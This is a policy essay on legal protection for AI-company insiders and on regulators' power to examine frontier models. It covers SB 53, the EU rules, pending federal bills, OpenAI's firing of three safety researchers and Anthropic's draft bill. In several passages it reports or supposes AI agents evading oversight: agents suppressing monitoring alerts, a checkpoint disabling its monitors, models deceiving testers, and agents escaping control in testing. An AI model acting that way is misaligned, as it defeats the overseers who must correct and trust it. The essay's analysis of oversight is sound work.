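Security rules are likely to get stricter. In September 2026 two senators introduced a bill, S. 5601, that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report on how they vet staff, control access, guard against insider threats and prevent theft of model weights. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), suppliers would have to recertify this information at least every 90 days. The danger is real, because a stolen model could give a hostile government the capabilities that insiders warn about. But controls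 that stop spies will tend to stop whistleblowers too, because server monitoring software can't distinguish between them when they copy the same folder.

A leaked log may not prove much. It is usually a text file that anyone could have edited, and the recipient has no original to compare it with. Asking the company whether the log is genuine would reveal the leak. An insider can also pick out ten alarming pages from thousands of dull ones without meaning to mislead anyone. Someone who knows where the full record is kept could check the extract against it, but would need access to it.

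Some evidence would do harm if it spread. Suppose an insider warns that a model will help a user make a pathogen more dangerous. The most convincing proof is the conversation in which it does so, but a reporter who received that conversation would also have the instructions. A responsible insider would probably describe it in general terms, which protects the public but leaves the recipient with much less to check.

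Model designs raise a similar problem. On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful while revealing less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", according to Hindustan Times, but also worried about starting an industry-wide race toward models that nobody can monitor. If the technique works as reported, publishing the details would help outsiders judge the danger, but it would also help competitors copy the technique.

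### What the law protects

Three measures already in force, and one bill before Congress, bear most directly on what an insider at a frontier developer can report.

| Measure | Who it covers | What they may report | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's safety and transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
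| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others who learned of the matter through work | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The company's own channel, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |
| US trade-secret immunity, enacted in 2016 | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal |
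| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or the insider's employer |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. The largest must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. In court, the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

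SB 53 defines a covered employee narrowly, although an earlier version of the bill extended to contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. A researcher on a safety team is probably covered, but an engineer who builds the training system and notices that a safety test never ran may not be. SB 53 would probably not have covered Coxon, both because he worked on pretraining and because he took his warning to the press. That may be one reason he released no documents, which weakens the inference that he had none worth releasing.

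The EU directive protects many more people. It applies to anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it, and it covers suspicions about breaches that have happened or are very likely to. An insider may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or at once if there is an imminent danger to the public interest or good reason to fear that someone will destroy the evidence. No contract can waive these rights. But insiders who used the EU's AI reporting tool in its first eight months could not count on them, because the directive did not yet cover the AI Act.

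This protection is harder to use outside Europe, and most frontier developers employ most of their staff in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but would probably struggle to enforce a European remedy against a dismissal in California. The AI Act also exempts research and development on a model before the company puts it on the market, so lawyers may dispute whether a report about a model that stays in-house concerns a breach of the act at all.

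The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create a broader federal rule. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. They would have six years to file a claim. Unlike the securities programme, the bill offers no reward for reporting.

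Senator Grassley's office reports that twenty-two organisations urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes Grassley's attempt in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. The bill could survive that change, since three of Grassley's original co-sponsors are Democrats.

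Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national safety rules for frontier developers and could alter what California has already done. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites the office of one of the bill's co-authors as saying that it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. By November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws, according to Lau and colleagues. The effect on SB 53's whistleblower provisions would depend on the final wording.

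### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a law or regulation. It would protect an AI researcher who reported that the company was defrauding investors, but not clearly one who reported that a new model deceived its supervisors, because no general law forbids companies from building such a model. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained of this gap.

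SB 53 closes part of this gap by letting an insider report a catastrophic danger without naming a broken rule. But the act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that deepened the delusions of a few dozen users would fall outside the definition.

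A gradual danger can fall outside it too. Suppose an employee believes that a new architecture will make models' reasoning unreadable within two years. Unreadable reasoning would make every later failure harder to catch, but the employee cannot point to a specific incident. The company's lawyers could argue that this is a disagreement about research strategy, and a court might agree.

A company's promises can make an otherwise lawful danger reportable. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company promises to test every new model for dangerous skills and then skips the test, an insider in a covered job can report a violation. This works well for claims about a company's practices, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

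The pending federal bill would go further. It defines an "AI violation" to include a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. This definition would cover many of the fears in the "Right to Warn" letter. A court would still have to decide what counts as specific, and a forecast like Coxon's, that the whole industry is heading toward disaster, would be a hard case.

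### Protection from retaliation and permission to take documents

A law against retaliation limits what an employer may do to someone who speaks, but it does not automatically entitle that person to copy files. An employee who tells the attorney general that a safety report is false has made a disclosure. If she first downloads the report and a thousand related messages to a personal drive, the company can say that it dismissed her for the download, and that may be the real reason.

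In US law, the 2016 trade-secret immunity comes closest to permitting an insider to hand over evidence. An insider who gives a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law. Congress made clear that the immunity does not excuse other unlawful acts, such as accessing material without authorisation. The immunity also does not protect the insider from dismissal. Because the insider must suspect a violation of law, it offers little to someone worried about a danger that breaks no law.

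The immunity can be uncertain even when an insider uses a lawyer. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a 2016 case in Massachusetts, an insurance company sued an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his attorney. He asked the court to dismiss the case because of the immunity. The judge refused because the court did not yet have the facts needed to establish it, and ordered him to return the documents. An insider at a frontier developer who took logs to a lawyer could face the same dispute over a much more valuable secret.

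European law gives insiders more protection when they take documents. An insider who meets the directive's conditions is not liable for acquiring the information, unless the way they acquired it was itself a crime, such as hacking into a restricted server. The directive's recitals, its introductory explanations, extend this protection to people who copy documents they could lawfully open, or remove them from the premises, even if their contract forbids it.

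For most insiders in the United States, the safest thing to give an official is probably what they remember. A covered employee can report, for example, that a particular checkpoint failed a particular test on 3 March and name the folder that holds the result. The official then knows exactly what to ask for, but the agency also needs the power to demand it and staff who can understand it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

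The dispute between OpenAI and three of its safety researchers shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from ordinary safety work. Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the readable chain of thought because it gives a rare view of how AI agents make decisions. Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI and other frontier developers were co-authors.

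In the summer of 2026, workers at several companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

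Greenblatt soon had a second reason to talk to OpenAI's staff, because METR hired him as a contractor to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on that inquiry. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

A few weeks after The Information's article about Astra, OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

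The researchers say OpenAI punished them for doing their jobs. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but only orally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

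Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had access to the account for recruiting work (a detail included in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*) and had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it at once and shared it with nobody. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company did not have a problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks she did wrong.

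On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies. They wrote that their dismissals had discouraged open discussion of safety, and asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full. They stood by the charge that the three had broken policies and committed a further breach of trust. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and encouraged critical debate about safety every day. They praised the researchers' work, agreed with them that the whole industry should keep its models monitorable,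 and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. They added that the company generally keeps employment matters private and that a public back-and-forth would not settle anything.

OpenAI has also said that it had not approved Signal for this work. Using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and OpenAI has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI had an obvious reason to investigate, because model designs are among its most valuable secrets and the press had just published a detailed story about one. Greenblatt, like the three researchers, denies leaking anything confidential.

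### What an outsider can establish about the dispute

Outsiders can confirm some of this background. The 2025 paper is public and shows that the researchers cared about readable reasoning long before OpenAI dismissed them. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, and no one disputes Korbak's role in that work. Both sides agree that an inquiry into sensitive information came before the dismissals.

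But none of this shows what the researchers told Greenblatt. He was both an outside campaigner for readable reasoning and a contractor on an inquiry that OpenAI had approved, so a technical detail about Astra might have been appropriate in one conversation and a breach in another. To tell which, an outsider would have to read the messages and compare them with whatever permission OpenAI had given. Some of the messages were set to disappear and have been deleted. Korbak says this is a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which may well be true, but it could leave OpenAI unable to prove a leak and the researchers unable to disprove one.

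The other large gap is the evidence OpenAI has not disclosed. The company may have good reasons to keep a serious further breach private, including the researchers' own privacy, but secrecy would also protect the company if the breach were trivial. An outsider who has seen none of the evidence should give the claim little weight either way.

Both explanations could be true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. The best test would be how OpenAI treated other staff who had used Signal with outside researchers, and its personnel files should show at least part of this. Balesni has raised a third possibility, that OpenAI's leaders made an honest mistake. He wrote that part of him wished it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

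In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and the whistleblower advocate Amber Scorah (2026) emphasise that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of motive because the leak inquiry had begun before the accord.

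In a similar earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. He said the company accused him of leaking because he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. Sayidali and colleagues describe another dispute, from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Three contested dismissals could indicate a pattern of retaliation, but critics are more likely than other employees to publicise a dismissal, so the public cases are a poor guide to how OpenAI treats its staff.

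A court could learn much more, because each side could demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. The researchers do not appear to have sued. If they worked in California, they would probably count as covered employees under SB 53, but their disclosures to METR and Redwood would be harder to protect, because both are private nonprofits and neither is on the act's list of recipients. Balesni's conversations with a board member and a senior executive might qualify as internal reports if he described a specific and substantial danger, not just a research direction he opposed. An insider therefore has some of the weakest legal protection when telling the people best equipped to check a technical warning.

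The dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside organisations, and Wang fears that staff will not tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have an interest in the claim, and nobody has published a measurement of it. Korbak also predicted that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, a prediction that outsiders can check. Later in October OpenAI said it had run a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, which counts against a complete withdrawal. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules on how their staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help OpenAI, because an employee who shared a secret could no longer claim that nobody had told him what he could share.

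## What regulators may demand and whether they can examine it

An insider can tell an official which checkpoint and test results to ask for, but whether the official can get them and learn anything from them depends on the agency. The argument for audit access depends on the premise that the bodies receiving warnings lack access to the systems. Most of them do lack it, but for different reasons. The European Commission has had a legal right to demand access to some models since August 2026 but has little experience of testing them. The United Kingdom has a team of government testers, but they have no legal power to demand anything from developers.

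### Five conditions for checking a warning

To check a warning, a public body needs:

1. jurisdiction, meaning that the law makes this kind of danger its business;
2. legal power to make the company hand over documents, testimony or the use of a model;
3. practical access, so that it actually receives the right checkpoint, logs or witnesses in a usable form;
4. expertise and computing capacity to make sense of what it receives;
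5. time to finish before the evidence disappears or the danger arrives.

Any one of these can fail even when the other four are met. Suppose an engineer reports that a specific checkpoint of an unreleased model switches off the software that monitors it. A consumer-protection agency may have no jurisdiction because no consumer has used the model. A government laboratory may have excellent testers but no right to demand the checkpoint. An agency with that right may still get a login to a newer version of the model, or a hundred thousand pages that omit the relevant documents. If it does get the right checkpoint, it may have nobody who can design the test and no servers to run it on. Even if it has all of these, the company may have replaced the model twice if the agency takes nine months.

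An agency with an 80% chance of meeting each of the five conditions, independently of the others, would have only about a 33% chance of meeting them all. The chance is probably higher for a well-funded agency, because a legislature that grants strong powers usually pays for some staff to use them.

### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its formal powers are the strongest of any body that an insider at a frontier developer might approach. Three articles of the act matter most, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

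Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts, so it could not simply forward an anonymous tip. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the act requires companies to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself, through a programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code". It can do this when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. It may also appoint outside experts to do the testing. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

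These powers cover models on the European market much better than models that stay in-house. A company's lawyers could cite the act's exemption for research and development to argue against handing over an unreleased checkpoint. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The disagreement matters because many of the insiders' warnings in 2026 concerned unreleased models.

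Before August, the Commission could get access to models only if companies offered it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a press briefing in May 2026 at which a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, but they had not yet discussed access. When a reporter asked whether the Commission had requested it, Regnier did not answer directly. He also gave no details of how the Commission would keep such access secure. This is a real difficulty because attackers would want to steal a login to a model that can break into networks.

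The AI Office's first formal step under its new powers was to request information from companies. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, but that number may well come from the training data requests, since Mondaq gives no count for the safety set.

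It is not entirely clear how binding these first requests were. The Commission titled them "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, makers of AI systems, the finished products built on models, need not answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine them for a misleading answer. Developers of the models themselves, however, must supply what the Commission asks for under Article 91 of the act. So the developers probably had to reply, but only with information. The office had not yet tested whether a reluctant company would give it access to a model.

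The AI Office's capacity is harder to judge. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can draw on the scientific panel's 60 experts. That is enough to read a company's test reports critically, but testing several frontier models in depth at once would probably require many more technical staff, or contractors.

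The office has some protection against delay. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of frontier developers, sets out the deadlines in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. They must also keep their documentation for at least five years, so an insider who uses the office's whistleblower tool can point to files that the company has promised to keep. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, can expect more requests for information and access.

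### California

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The companies write these summaries, and the act does not let the office check them against the models.

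The attorney general, Rob Bonta, may receive reports from covered employees and can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The act gives him no right to inspect a model either.

The incident rule also has gaps. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so one that monitors its models badly can report late without breaking the rule. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days afterwards. Not every break-in counts as a critical safety incident, because most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. An attack that hurts nobody is reportable mainly if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception.

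California's Government Code lets Bonta subpoena documents, testimony and tangible things in an investigation, so he did not need SB 53 to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this power to the use of a running model. His office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, about ten weeks after the company disclosed the attack.

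Seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that its controls were strict. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

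He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. In a passage reproduced in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he writes that the company had sent him little beyond public material, "self-serving blog posts" and several dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and had published both its own technical report and an independent one. Pusateri also said OpenAI was being singled out over a problem that every major developer has found.

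No court has ruled on any of this, and only Bonta's side has described what OpenAI sent him. If his description is accurate, the state's lawyers had the legal power to compel records but still knew little beyond what OpenAI had chosen to publish. Some of the most damaging material in the complaint comes from the company itself, including its October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts. The lawsuit should improve the state's position, because a judge can order a defendant to produce documents and penalise it for refusing. But the state reached that stage 17 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, long enough for routine logs to have been deleted.

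California also has a financial reason to go easy on its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The money did not stop Bonta from suing, but it could still influence how much the legislature spends on inspectors.

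On 14 October the attorneys general of eight other states each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). At least six states had previously hired outside law firms to sue technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. States can hire outside engineers in the same way, so a shortage of in-house expertise need not be permanent.

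### New York

In 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an industry-wide alert inviting workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists the laws she may use, including a state statute on protecting personal data and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with hacking. She also has broad authority over unlawful business conduct and can subpoena witnesses and documents when she suspects repeated fraud or illegality.

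None of these laws was written for AI. If an insider reported that a company's agents had broken into a hospital's database, James could probably act under more than one of them. She would have more trouble acting on a danger that isn't illegal, such as a model that deceives its testers.

From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety measures and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. It also gives the attorney general express authority to sue. Kodama and Chen describe the act as otherwise quite similar to SB 53, though it demands more detailed safety frameworks. James will therefore have more documents to compare with an insider's account. But the portal may bring her more technical warnings than her lawyers can assess, and the act does not give them access to the models.

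### Federal agencies and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and it can order companies to file special reports even when it suspects no violation. In September 2025 it used that power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test companion chatbots. A year later it was investigating frontier developers more broadly. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* refers to reports at the end of September 2026 that this inquiry was likely to escalate.

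The FTC's most useful power here is its authority over deceptive claims. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous skills, and an insider says it skipped the tests, the agency can demand the test records and compare them with the promise. It would be harder for the FTC to pursue a danger that the company never promised to prevent, especially in a model that no customer uses. The FTC's investigators are mostly lawyers and economists, who would need outside help to test a frontier model.

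The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also compel documents and testimony, but its job is to protect investors, so it can do less about catastrophic risks that a company has candidly disclosed. For example, it could act on an insider's report that Anthropic's share prospectus describes a safeguard that does not exist. It could do much less with a report that Anthropic's models are exactly as dangerous as the prospectus warns, because investors would already have been told.

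A congressional committee has the widest jurisdiction, since it can investigate almost anything Congress could legislate on, but usually only the majority party can issue subpoenas. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Sam Altman after OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers were in the minority, so they could not compel him to answer. From January 2027 Democratic chairs will be able to compel answers. If a company resists, the committee may need the Justice Department or a court to enforce its subpoena, and a court fight can last longer than the two-year Congress in which it began. Congress also has few technical staff, and it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

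The federal government can sometimes stop a model without examining it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes court blocks for risky AI models* describes the order as a restriction on foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, and adds that the Commerce Department later rescinded it. An official who is worried enough can act on an unchecked claim, but doing so doesn't tell the government whether the claim is true, and it does a lot of harm if the claim is false.

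### Testing by consent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, has staff who test models. It works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It can also test any model whose developer has published the weights, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. But it cannot make a company hand over a closed model. The article describes a draft bill, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, that would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years.

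CAISI would probably count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, so a covered employee in California could report a danger to it with legal protection. CAISI's staff might understand the warning and know which experiment would show whether it was correct, but they would need the accused company's permission to run it.

The UK AI Security Institute has the same difficulty, though it has more resources. It sits within a government department, and in 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. In May 2026, while the European Commission was still negotiating over Mythos, The Decoder reported that the institute was the only government body to have tested the model directly. It did so even though no statute obliges companies to cooperate.

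When testing is voluntary, a company may share more because the testers cannot fine it, and the two sides can start work without lawyers. But the company also decides which checkpoint the testers see, how long they have and whether they may return. If it offers a later checkpoint than the one an insider warned about, the institute can object but cannot require the earlier one. American insiders also have less legal protection if they take evidence to a British body, because SB 53 does not list foreign agencies among the recipients it covers and US trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials.

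### Power without capacity, and capacity without power

The table compares the main bodies on the five conditions.

| Body | Jurisdiction | Power to compel | Route to a closed model | Expertise and computing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Models on the EU market; unreleased models are disputed | Information, documents and use of a model | Formal request under Article 92 | Some technical staff, plus 60 outside experts | Incident reports in 2 to 15 days |
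| California attorney general | Breaches of SB 53, unfair practices, public nuisance | Documents and testimony | Court order, uncertain | Mainly lawyers; can hire experts | 17 weeks from OpenAI's disclosure to lawsuit |
| New York attorney general | Unlawful business conduct; RAISE Act from 2027 | Documents and testimony | Court order, uncertain | Mainly lawyers; can hire experts | 72-hour incident reports from 2027 |
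| FTC | Unfair or deceptive practices | Documents, answers and testimony | Court order, uncertain | Mainly lawyers and economists | Investigations often take more than a year |
| SEC | Harm to investors | Documents and testimony | Unlikely to need one | Mainly financial | Investigations often take more than a year |
| Congress | Almost any subject | Documents and testimony | Company's consent in practice | Few technical staff | Court fights can outlast a Congress |
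| CAISI | Research and advice | None | Company's consent | Specialist testers | Depends on the company |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and advice | None | Company's consent | More than 100 technical staff | Depends on the company |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can compel testimony and sue, but he complains that he received little of use in the Hugging Face case. Even if OpenAI had sent him every log, his lawyers would have needed specialists to read them. The UK institute has such specialists, and they could probably tell within weeks whether a model disables its monitors, provided the company gives them continued access to the right version.

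Combining the power to demand access with the capacity to test is hard. The institute works for a foreign government and depends on the companies' goodwill, which it might lose by helping a prosecutor. The AI Office comes closest to having both, since Article 92 lets it hire outside testers and fine a company that refuses them access. So some receiving bodies do have access by consent, and one has a legal right to it that it has barely begun to use. The United States, where most of the models and most of the insiders are, still has no agency that can both insist on seeing a particular model and test it properly.

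### Anthropic's draft federal bill

State powers may also shrink. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress, and the company confirmed it was genuine. The draft would require frontier developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. In return, it would override ("preempt") some state laws.

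*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting as the areas affected. The draft would remove most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California's emergency office could lose both its incident reports and its summaries of internal risk, and James could lose her 72-hour reports before many had arrived. Anthropic says the draft leaves state whistleblower laws alone. An insider in California could still warn the attorney general, but he would have fewer company documents to check the warning against. One of SB 53's two grounds for a protected report is a breach of the act's own transparency rules, and that ground might also lose most of its meaning.

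The draft would make it hard to halt a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the Commerce Department would have to seek an order from a federal judge in Washington, and that no other federal agency could suspend a model on its own. According to Wiblin, the order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

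The bill's effect on a state's power to halt a model is less clear. The draft lists that power as one states would lose, but Wiblin points out that the clause is not connected to the part of the bill that preempts state law. As written, states would keep the power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reads the bill as an attempt to take it away from both legislatures and courts. He also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who argues that a court order against a dangerous model would be harder to get than it is today. Calvin's reading fits the clause's apparent purpose, although a court would start from the bill's text.

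Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill in a statement, most of which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company wanted preemption to be narrow and to be traded for a federal standard that is stronger and broader overall. He said it was probably time to re-evaluate the draft's damage thresholds, and noted that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as a public release. He also said the power to stop a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse.

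That last worry is reasonable, since the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend models in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they did not trust the executive to use them responsibly. But distrust of the federal executive is a poor reason to take power away from the states. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that a judge would still rule on each case but no single official would decide whether to bring one.

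Within days, Anthropic said its preemption language was "not precise enough" and it would rewrite it. Cimino promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models, but he did not promise that states could order a shutdown themselves. In early November, the law firm Baker Botts still described the text as an early, private draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

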